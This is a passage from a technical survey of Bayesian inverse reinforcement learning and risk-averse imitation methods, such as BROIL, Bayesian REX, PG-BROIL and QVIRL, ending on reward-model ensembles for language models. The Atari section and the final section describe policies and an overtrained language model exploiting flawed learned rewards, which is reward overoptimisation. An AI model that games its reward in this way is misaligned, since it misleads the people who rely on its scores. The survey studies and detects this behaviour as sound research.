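This is good evidence against a worst case over all reward functions, but weaker evidence against a worst case over only those that fit the demonstration, because the worst-case bound ignores which actions the demonstrator chose.

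Brown and Niekum also checked their bound against known reward functions in 200 random grids. With one demonstration, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and held in 98% of grids. An earlier theoretical guarantee exceeded the true loss by 143 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get within 0.94. However, they drew the true weights at random from the range over which their prior was uniform, so the test does not show how the bound performs with a bad prior.

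### A linear program for the mean and the tail

Brown and Niekum could improve a policy only by changing one action at a time and checking whether the policy's value at risk fell. Brown and colleagues replaced value at risk with CVaR so they could find the best policy directly. They call their method Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL).

BROIL describes a policy by its occupancies. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. A list of non-negative numbers is a valid set of occupancies if, for every state s,

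Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first sum is over actions and the second is over all states and actions. In words, the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. To recover the policy, the robot divides each u(s, a) by the total for its state.

The return under the sampled reward function Rᵢ is ρᵢ = Σ u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), which is linear in the occupancies. For CVaR over the worst fraction q, BROIL uses the definition as a maximum over σ. The shortfall below σ is not linear, so each sample gets an extra variable zᵢ that must be at least 0 and at least σ − ρᵢ. Since a larger zᵢ lowers the objective, the solver makes each one as small as it can, which is exactly the shortfall. With pᵢ as the probability of sample i, the complete problem is to choose u, σ and z to maximise

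λ Σ pᵢρᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢzᵢ],

subject to these constraints. A problem with S states, A actions and N samples has S × A + N + 1 variables.

BROIL takes one tail average over the whole return, so each sampled reward function applies to the entire route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried letting the worst sample change at every step, as it can under nested risk measures. This worked better in their tests, probably because no single sample had to assign low reward to every kind of terrain. The per-step minimum therefore partly made up for the rough approximation of the posterior.

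### Return or margin over the demonstrator

BROIL can apply the objective to the return or to the margin over the demonstrator's return. At λ = 1 both versions favour the same policy, because the demonstrator's mean return does not depend on the robot's policy. When λ < 1, the objective also depends on the worst samples, and subtracting the demonstrator's return can change which samples those are.

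Suppose the posterior has two samples. In the first, each white or red cell costs 0.7. In the second, a white cell costs 0.1 and a red cell costs 1. The demonstrator again crossed six white cells. The robot, starting elsewhere, can take a detour over six white cells or a shortcut over two white cells and one red.

| | First sample | Second sample | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detour, return | −4.2 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
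| Shortcut, return | −2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Detour, margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, margin | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

A robot that maximizes its worst-case return takes the shortcut, because the main risk to its return is a high penalty on every cell. It takes the detour if it instead maximizes its worst-case margin over the demonstrator. High penalties on white cells would have lowered the demonstrator's return too, so only red cells can make the robot do worse than the demonstrator.

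Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a cautious robot needs a reference point because adding a constant to the features can change which policy has the best worst case, even though it never changes which has the highest expected return. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the designer has to decide what the robot should compare itself with. The researchers tried the starting state, typical behaviour in the training environment and the other available routes. Comparing with training behaviour worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

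### Two experiments

Brown and colleagues' first experiment uses a prior over reward functions and no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each one a robot can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost distribution has a tail that gets longer as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and optimised for the worst 1%, so each policy's tail average depends on only 20 samples.

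The second experiment uses the red-and-white grid, where the worst 5% of the posterior consists of 100 samples. The last column gives the results for the margin objective.

| Weight on the mean, λ | Machine | Red-and-white grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sometimes replaces parts in states 2 and 3, always in state 4 | Avoids red cells entirely |
| Between 0 and 1 | Replaces parts at random, more often at lower weights | Becomes more willing to cross red as λ rises |
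| 1 | Never replaces parts | Takes the shortcut through red |

Repairing at random is a hedge. Neglect is expensive in some samples and parts are expensive in others, so mixing the two actions avoids the worst of both. Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little expected return greatly improved the tail. The size of this trade-off depends on the assumed cost distribution, because there were no data to update it.

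With the return objective, the grid robot instead took a shortcut through the red cell on the far right, even at λ = 0, because some samples penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones, as in the example above. A maximally cautious robot can therefore either avoid red cells or cross them, depending on what the designer chose to protect.

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL and with maximum entropy IRL, which matches the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping actions as random as possible. Both alternatives produced erratic policies. LPAL avoided red but did not always reach the exit quickly, and maximum entropy IRL sometimes moved away from the exit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LPAL, because the researchers removed its assumption about which features are good and bad. Without it, LPAL matches the demonstrator's cell counts as closely as possible, even from starting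 points where a shorter route would be enough.

BROIL beat both alternatives on mean return and on CVaR, but the researchers calculated these scores on the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised over. When the score matches BROIL's objective, with the same λ and tail fraction, no other policy can do better, so its lead was guaranteed. The experiment does show how much the alternatives lose if the posterior is right. Testing what happens if it is wrong would require scoring the policies under reward functions from another source, such as a different prior or a demonstrator who makes different mistakes.

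The optimisation itself takes little compute. BROIL's linear program for a 60 × 60 grid took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. In 2008, LPAL took 31 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid, using an ordinary desktop computer. But BROIL's time excludes sampling the posterior. With the 500 warm-up samples that Brown and colleagues used, drawing 2,000 usable samples requires solving at least 2,500 planning problems.

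### What one posterior takes for granted

BROIL protects against reward functions that are plausible under the posterior. The posterior depends on the prior, the features and the rationality coefficient β, and BROIL takes a single choice of each as given.

Neither experiment tests how the choice of prior affects the results. In the machine problem, a prior with a shorter tail on the cost of neglect would give less reason to repair anything, and if that prior were wrong, no demonstration could correct it. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left other priors to future work.

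The features limit which reward functions the robot can consider. If no combination of features can penalize lava, no sampled reward function will, not even among the worst 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came close to this case when they described terrain using a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and the target. Their robot was much worse at avoiding lava than when it used raw sensor readings, which differed between lava and the other terrains.

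The rationality coefficient has been studied more. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. For coefficients above 1 and up to 10, their bounds were accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. At 50, the bounds often understated the true loss because the robot treated mistakes as preferences. Brown and colleagues used 10 in the grid and reported very similar results for other values. They note that a large coefficient makes the cautious return policy copy all the demonstrator's actions, whereas at 10 it differs from the demonstration in one cell.

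Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why overestimating the rationality coefficient β does more harm than underestimating it. If the demonstrator's choice is worse than the best one by d under the true reward function, its likelihood under that function is at most e^(−βd). For d = 0.5, this is 0.61 at β = 1, 0.007 at β = 10 and about 10⁻¹¹ at β = 50. CVaR over the worst 5% can increase a reward function's weight by at most a factor of twenty, which is far too little to make up for the likelihood at β = 50.

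If the demonstrator never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any coefficient, and a low coefficient only makes the posterior wider than necessary. This is still a disadvantage for a tail-optimising robot, since a wider posterior has a worse tail. Ghosal and colleagues did not measure this effect, because their robots planned for the posterior mean.

They recommend estimating the coefficient from people pursuing a known goal. In simulations with four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each, robots given the estimated value did about as well as robots given the true value. Bajgar and colleagues, testing a faster approximate method, also found that slightly underestimating the coefficient was better than overestimating it. The choice of coefficient explained more of the variation in their results as the number of demonstrations grew.

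A theoretical result appears to contradict this. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β, but not to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a theorem to the same effect, in which the learned reward function still ranks all policies correctly when β is wrong.

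The two findings are compatible. The likelihood depends only on β multiplied by the rewards, so a robot that knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities can offset a β that is double the correct value by halving every reward. With only a few demonstrations, the robot does not know those probabilities, and its β determines how sure it becomes. Brown and colleagues also fix the overall size of the reward weights, so the robot cannot rescale them.

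### Varying the assumptions

A credal version of Bayesian IRL could keep a set of priors and a set of rationality coefficients β. In the room with one red tile, suppose the prior probability of harm is between 25% and 75% and β is between 1 and 5. The robot sees one person go around the tile.

| β | Prior probability of harm | Probability of the detour | Probability of harm afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
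| 1 | 25% | 0.42 | 36% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.54 | 84% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.26 | 86% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.67 | 98% |

If the designer fixes β at 5, full Bayesian updating gives a range of 86–98%, and a maximin robot cordons off the tile. If β can be anywhere from 1 to 5, the range widens to 36–98% and the robot goes around the tile. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the last row, so the robot infers from a single detour that the person is competent and the tile is almost certainly harmful. A threshold of 0.7 gives 61–98%, and the robot still cordons off the tile. The choice of updating rule therefore matters as much for β as for the prior.

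Existing robust methods tend to vary things other than the prior or the rationality coefficient. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (2024) protects against errors in the observations by looking for the utility functions that do best under the worst distribution of data within a fixed distance of the noisy sample. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a set of distributions over reward functions for language models, and proves that these distributions affect its objective only through their mean rewards. Neither method recomputes a reward posterior for a range of priors or coefficients.

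### Keeping every reward function that fits

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses no prior and treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. A demonstration means that the demonstrator's return is within some amount t of the best possible, and a comparison means that one route or policy returns at least as much as another. The feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all the constraints, and the robot chooses the output with the smallest worst-case error over that set.

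The Rob-ReL algorithm applies this approach to estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, that the feasible set allows. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst-case error is (M − m)/2. Finding m and finding M are both convex problems. The amount of data that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows as the inverse square of the permitted error.

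In one example, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of routes. It uses this feedback to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true value is 0.39. The feasible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback are not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers.

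A posterior would probably give a narrower range, but part of the extra precision would come from the prior. Rob-ReL's range contains the truth as long as the constraints are correct, and the designer can use its width to decide whether to collect more feedback. The drawback is that a reward function that barely fits the feedback counts as much as any other. Rob-ReL also does not plan, so a robot that has to choose a route would need a different algorithm.

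The choice of updating rule matters little in Rob-ReL, which classifies each reward function only as compatible or incompatible with the feedback. Full Bayesian, threshold and maximum-likelihood updating would all keep the same reward functions. This binary classification also allows Rob-ReL to learn starting from complete ignorance, which full Bayesian updating cannot do under the Boltzmann model.

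However, strict constraints make mistakes more harmful. If Alice answers one comparison wrongly, Rob-ReL can discard her true reward function, and further feedback will not bring it back. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly finds that models that assume a perfect demonstrator tolerate no misspecification, whereas the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. Lazzati and Metelli's allowance t loosens the constraint on demonstrations, but the designer must choose t, much as a Bayesian designer must choose β.

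## Imitation experiments with approximate posteriors

BROIL, the linear program for the mean and the tail, needs a list of reward functions drawn from the posterior and a world small enough to solve exactly. In larger problems, the list takes too long to compute, because standard Bayesian IRL solves a planning problem at every step of its random walk. In an Atari video game, that means training a new game-playing network at each step. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, put the time at more than ten hours per sample on a fast graphics processor. At that rate, solving the at least 2,500 problems needed for the red-and-white grid would take nearly three years.

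One way to avoid planning is to work backwards. Getting Q-values from rewards requires planning, but getting rewards from Q-values takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore proposes Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, and checks the rewards against the prior and the Q-values against the demonstrations. Its samples are accurate enough to serve as a reference for other methods. But it is still a random walk, and it scales poorly as the number of unknowns grows.

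### Ranked demonstrations

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, removes planning from the likelihood by using different data. A person ranks pairs of demonstrations, and the model gives the probability that they prefer demonstration j to demonstration i as

exp(β · R(j)) / [exp(β · R(i)) + exp(β · R(j))],

where R(i) is the total reward along demonstration i. Computing this requires neither planning nor access to the game.

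A network first learns to turn what is on the screen into 64 numbers. It trains on the rankings and on side tasks, such as predicting which button the player pressed between two moments. The researchers then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, so only those weights (the last layer) remain uncertain. They total each of the 64 numbers over each demonstration once, so each step of the random walk needs only short multiplications. With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

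The posterior therefore covers only the last layer. If the frozen features omit something that the player cares about, every sample omits it too. The method also needs enough rankings. In 100 random 6 × 6 grids, Bayesian REX with five ranked random walks fell short of the best possible return by 0.42 on average, while standard Bayesian IRL with five optimal demonstrations fell short by 0.03. With ten of each, both fell short by 0.02.

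On Atari, the researchers trained agents on the posterior mean reward and compared them with T-REX, which fits a single reward network to the same rankings. The agents could not see the game scores, but the researchers ranked the demonstrations by those scores, so the rankings contained no mistakes.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 |
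| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 |

The agents beat the best demonstration in every game. In Enduro, an agent trained on the single most probable reward sample scored only 135, so averaging over the posterior helped there. But none of these agents was cautious, because maximising the mean does not account for the spread of the posterior.

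### Catching policies that exploit the reward

Brown and colleagues used the spread of the reward samples to check finished policies. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, they could calculate a policy's return under every sample after estimating its average feature totals once. They then compared the mean return with the 5th percentile, or 5% value at risk. One test policy never pressed a button. In some games this keeps the agent alive until the emulator stops, so a learned reward that is slightly positive at every step gives the policy a high predicted return.

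| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | Trained on the true score | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the true score | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Seaquest | Trained on the true score | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
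| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy looks good by its mean return under the posterior but bad by the lower tail. In Breakout, it also looks bad by the lower tail, but the best player in the table looks far worse. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the posterior had little evidence about what happens when a player reaches the upper bricks. In Seaquest, the tail check failed to flag the idle policy, because about 95% of the samples gave it a return of at least 842.

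A little more data fixed both failures. In Breakout, adding one ranked run of each suspect policy raised the 5th percentile to 289 for the good player and lowered it to −13.5 for the idle one. In Seaquest, adding one ranked stretch of idling lowered the 5th percentile for idling to −578.

An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave the idle policy the lowest predicted mean in all five games, including Seaquest. But its 5th percentiles were less useful. In Beam Rider, the best of four partly trained policies had a lower 5th percentile than the worst.

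### A policy gradient for the tail

A linear program with a variable for every state and action can't handle a robot arm whose joints move continuously. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear program with a policy gradient method, PG-BROIL, which runs a policy and then nudges its parameters in the direction that raises the objective.

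In each round, the robot runs its current policy several times and scores those same runs under every sampled reward function. Let vᵢ be the average score under sample i, pᵢ the sample's probability and q the tail fraction. BROIL gives the mean a weight of λ and the tail average a weight of 1 − λ, and the tail average is the maximum over σ of σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ(σ − vᵢ)₊. As a function of σ, this expression consists of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ. Its maximum is therefore at one of those values, and the robot finds the cut-off σ* by trying each of them. It then holds σ* fixed and differentiates. A sample with vᵢ above σ* contributes nothing to the tail term, while each sample at or below σ* contributes pᵢ/q times the gradient of vᵢ. Adding the mean term gives

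Σ pᵢ [λ + ((1 − λ)/q) · 1(vᵢ ≤ σ*)] ∇vᵢ,

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With five equally probable samples, the worst 40% as the tail and λ = 0.5, the two samples in the tail get a weight of 0.35 each and the other three get 0.10.

The standard policy gradient formula supplies ∇vᵢ. It is the average over runs of

Σ ∇log π(a | s) · Aᵢ(s, a),

where the sum is over the steps of a run and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better that action is, under sample i, than the policy's usual behaviour. Only Aᵢ depends on the sample, so the robot can merge the advantages into one weighted advantage and pass it to an ordinary policy gradient algorithm.

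The extra compute goes to evaluating the reward once per sample for every step of every run, and to calculating the advantages. The robot needs no extra experience in its environment, and collecting that experience is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning.

The formula counts the sample at the cut-off in full, although an exact tail average may count only part of it. This matters when there are few samples. With seven equally probable hypotheses and the worst 5% as the tail, the worst hypothesis should have a weight of 1 in the tail term, but the formula gives it (1/7)/0.05, or about 2.9. At λ = 0.5, the robot is then as cautious as an exact tail average would make it at about λ = 0.26.

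### Tests with a given prior

Javed and colleagues first gave the robot a distribution over rewards directly. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the reward was the cart's position times an unknown number with seven possible values from −1 to 0.2. The left of the track was better on average, but the middle was safe under every value. In a navigation task, crossing a grey region was worth +5 on average, with a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm could enter a region with an 80% chance of a bonus of 2 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 2.

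As λ fell, the cart and the navigating robot gave up expected return for a better tail, and the arm entered the uncertain region less often. The navigating robot went straight through the grey region at high λ and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. But its policy at λ = 0 was worse than at λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the tail. Since λ = 0 optimises only the tail, the training must have failed. The researchers attribute this to samples entering and leaving the tail abruptly.

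In all three tasks, the worst hypothesis is probable enough to fill the tail by itself, so at λ = 0 the objective is maximin over the hypotheses. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether averaging over a tail works better than taking the worst case. The researchers also found that λ had little or no effect when the tail covered the worst 20% or more.

### Tests with an inferred posterior

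The next experiments used Bayesian REX to infer a posterior from a few ranked demonstrations, with two or three hand-chosen features. In the first task, TrashBot learns from three ranked pairs to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border. In the second, the Reacher arm learns from five ranked pairs that never show the uncertain region, then has to work in settings where that region may block its path.

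| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning (copies actions) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL (matches the demonstrator's behaviour) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL (GAIL with caution about chance events) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
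| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both methods start from the same kind of posterior but differ in the objective. In Reacher, the weight on the uncertain region ranged from −1 to 1 across the samples and was positive on average, so the agent that maximised the mean often entered that region.

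The TrashBot result is more surprising, because the cautious robot also collected five times as much rubbish. The demonstrations left it unclear whether the person liked the rubbish or the white floor, and the mean reward gave both about the same weight. Some posterior samples gave the white floor a negative weight, so a policy that just stayed there had low returns in the tail. Optimising the tail lowers the expected return under the posterior, but it can raise the true return when the posterior mean is misleading.

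In the Atari game Boxing, with three ranked pairs, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, while the other five methods had margins between −15.0 and 1.7. The agents that maximised a single or mean reward concentrated on landing hits and ignored the risk of being hit.

The size of these gains is uncertain. For TrashBot and Boxing, the researchers reported the value of λ that worked best under the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. They also kept only 20 posterior samples, so TrashBot's worst 5% was a single reward function. In a separate comparison with GAIL, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1.

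### Distributions over Q-values

Bayesian REX needs rankings. To learn from unranked demonstrations at scale, Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used variational inference to approximate the posterior. Their method, AVRIL, trains one network to output a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and a second to output a single set of Q-values. For each demonstrated step, it maximises

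log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + κ · log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where q is the learned reward distribution and KL is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. The first term fits the demonstrated actions and the last ties the rewards to the Q-values, with a strength κ that the designer chooses (the paper writes it as λ). There is no planning problem inside the loop, which let the researchers apply Bayesian IRL to real medical records.

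However, many sets of Q-values can explain the same demonstrations, and AVRIL ties its rewards to just one of them. If a reward has a standard normal prior and the Q-values imply a reward equal to the prior mean, the last two terms together are largest when q has a variance of 1 − κ. Seeing the same step a hundred times multiplies both terms by a hundred and leaves that variance unchanged, so the variance depends on the designer's choice of κ and not on the amount of data.

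Bajgar and colleagues found this sensitivity to κ in a 3 × 3 grid, using a version of AVRIL they had adapted to known transition probabilities. At κ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where near-exact sampling gave 40–64. At κ = 0.5, it was almost zero in eight states, and at κ = 0.1, the distribution was close to the prior.

Their method, QVIRL, learns a distribution over the optimal Q-values. A network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, and pairs with similar embeddings have correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, so demonstrations can provide information about the differences between Q-values but not their level.

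QVIRL then makes two approximations. Getting rewards from Q-values requires the distribution of the largest of several normally distributed values, which QVIRL approximates with another normal distribution. To get the likelihood, it averages the Boltzmann probability over the uncertain Q-values, using a formula that shrinks the differences between actions' Q-values, and shrinks more uncertain differences more. If β = 2 and one of two actions has a Q-value higher by 1, the demonstrator picks it with probability 0.88. If that difference has a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.79. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against the distance between the implied rewards and the prior.

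### Calibration and Atari from pixels

Bajgar and colleagues compared both methods with ValueWalk on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each grid had five demonstrations of at most five steps. They chose AVRIL's κ to match ValueWalk on ten other grids, which gave AVRIL an advantage.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
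| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL is badly overconfident, since nearly half of the true rewards fall outside its 90% intervals. QVIRL looks almost perfect on the first three measures, but these are not very demanding because the true rewards came from a distribution close to the prior. A robot that ignored the demonstrations would also have had about 90% of the true rewards inside its intervals, with a log density of about −2.5. The last row is a better test, and there QVIRL is much closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL is, though not identical to it.

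QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, using 20 expert runs of each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL gave the highest probability to the expert's actions in new runs of both games. Training on one graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, compared with 2–15 minutes on one processor core for the smaller tasks.

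These Atari results don't test the posterior's tail, because there is no exact posterior to compare against at that scale and the experiment did not use a cautious objective. In large or continuous problems, the designer also has to choose how much weight to give the prior, so the result no longer comes from Bayes' rule alone.

### What approximation does to the tail

On the 100 grids, the researchers measured how useful each posterior was to a cautious robot. For each method, they computed one policy that maximised the mean return and another that maximised the average return over the worst 10% of that method's own posterior. They scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The ± figures are standard errors.

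| Posterior and objective | True return | Mean over ValueWalk's posterior | Worst 10% of ValueWalk's posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, worst 10% | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, worst 10% | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
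| AVRIL, worst 10% | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

With ValueWalk's near-exact posterior, optimising the tail raised it by 2.2 and lowered mean return under the posterior by 4.4, but did not reduce true return. With QVIRL's posterior, it raised the tail by only 0.7, and lowered mean return by 16.8 and true return by 3.9. The cautious QVIRL robot therefore lost about 24 units of mean return for each unit gained in the tail, compared with two for the ValueWalk robot.

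Some of these differences are small relative to their standard errors. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be about 3.6 for ValueWalk's gain of 2.2, 4.8 for QVIRL's gain of 0.7 and 2.8 for QVIRL's loss of 3.9 in true return. The comparisons use the same 100 grids, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. ValueWalk's gain probably has the right sign, because that policy optimised the quantity in the last column. QVIRL's loss of 16.8 in mean return is clear, at more than three standard errors.

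In these grids, the choice of posterior also had a clearer effect than the choice of objective. A robot that maximised the mean under ValueWalk's more accurate posterior had a tail of 59.9, about ten units better than a robot that optimised the tail under QVIRL's.

The mean return depends only on the mean reward in each state, so an approximation can get the spread wrong and still lead to a good policy. The tail depends on how the rewards vary together and how low they fall in the bad cases. QVIRL uses normal distributions, which are symmetric, but in the 3 × 3 grid many of the near-exact reward posteriors had a longer tail on the low side. A symmetric distribution with the right mean and variance tends to understate such a tail. Averaging over the worst 10% of cases also gives each of them ten times the weight it has in the mean, so any errors in them count ten times as much.

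AVRIL shows the opposite pattern. Its mean-maximising policy did worse than random, and optimising the tail improved all three scores. As with TrashBot, caution helped because the posterior mean was a poor guide. So when a cautious policy beats a mean-maximising one under the true reward, the result may be better evidence of a flawed posterior than of the value of caution.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

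In active IRL, a robot can also use its uncertainty to choose the state from which the expert demonstrates next. ActiveVaR, which Daniel Brown, Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum proposed in 2018, picks the state where the robot's policy has the highest value at risk for lost return. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) adds two rules based on expected information gain. Reward-EIG picks the demonstration expected to reveal the most about the reward. PAC-EIG picks demonstrations only for information that could change the policy, so once the robot knows to avoid lava, it no longer seeks demonstrations to learn exactly how bad lava is.

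Under an earlier rule, the robot requests demonstrations from the states where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. This fails to separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the expert's choices. In a grid with a "jail" cell that no action can leave, all actions there are equally good, so the expert's choice stays unpredictable however much the robot knows. With the earlier rule, the robot requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful, while both new rules led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

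On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting cells, the expert labelled one state at a time. A version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot is likely to visit reached zero true regret within 50 labels. ActiveVaR, Reward-EIG and the unweighted PAC-EIG all had higher regret. When the robot could start anywhere on an 8 × 8 grid, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new rules, so most of the advantage on the larger grid came from ignoring irrelevant states.

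The researchers also proved an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs before the policy is close to optimal with high posterior probability. It is the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes, but it is extremely loose. For 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4, a permitted loss of 0.1 and a 10% chance of exceeding it, the bound is about 9 × 10¹² demonstrations.

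Active learning also depends on the quality of the posterior. In random grids, with up to 30 demonstrations requested using Reward-EIG, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags, QVIRL started with one full demonstration and selected the starting state for each new ten-step segment. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did substantially better than random requests for the same number of segments. The expert was a trained network in a simulator that could restart from any chosen state, which is harder to arrange with a person and a real spacecraft.

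## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

Developers often train language models on ranked pairs, the kind of data that Bayesian REX uses. People compare two responses to a prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The model's probability that a person prefers one response has the same form as in Bayesian REX, so it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

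The developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, then use it to improve the language model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n responses with the language model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, they adjust the language model to raise its average score. They normally subtract from that score a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original, to limit how far the model drifts. In this section, β is the strength of that penalty.

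Both methods search for unusually high scores, and some scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. An overtrained model was asked to name a company that gives back to the community, and it repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The learned reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

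In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues introduced a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judges. It labels the preferences used to train smaller reward models, and its score later serves as the measure of true quality. Researchers can then track the gold score and the smaller model's score throughout training without paying people to judge every response.

### Several fits to the same preferences

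In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Such models can disagree even about ordinary text. In a 2024 talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Aditya Gopalan described ten independently trained reward models that gave quite different scores to the same harmless answer about Superman.

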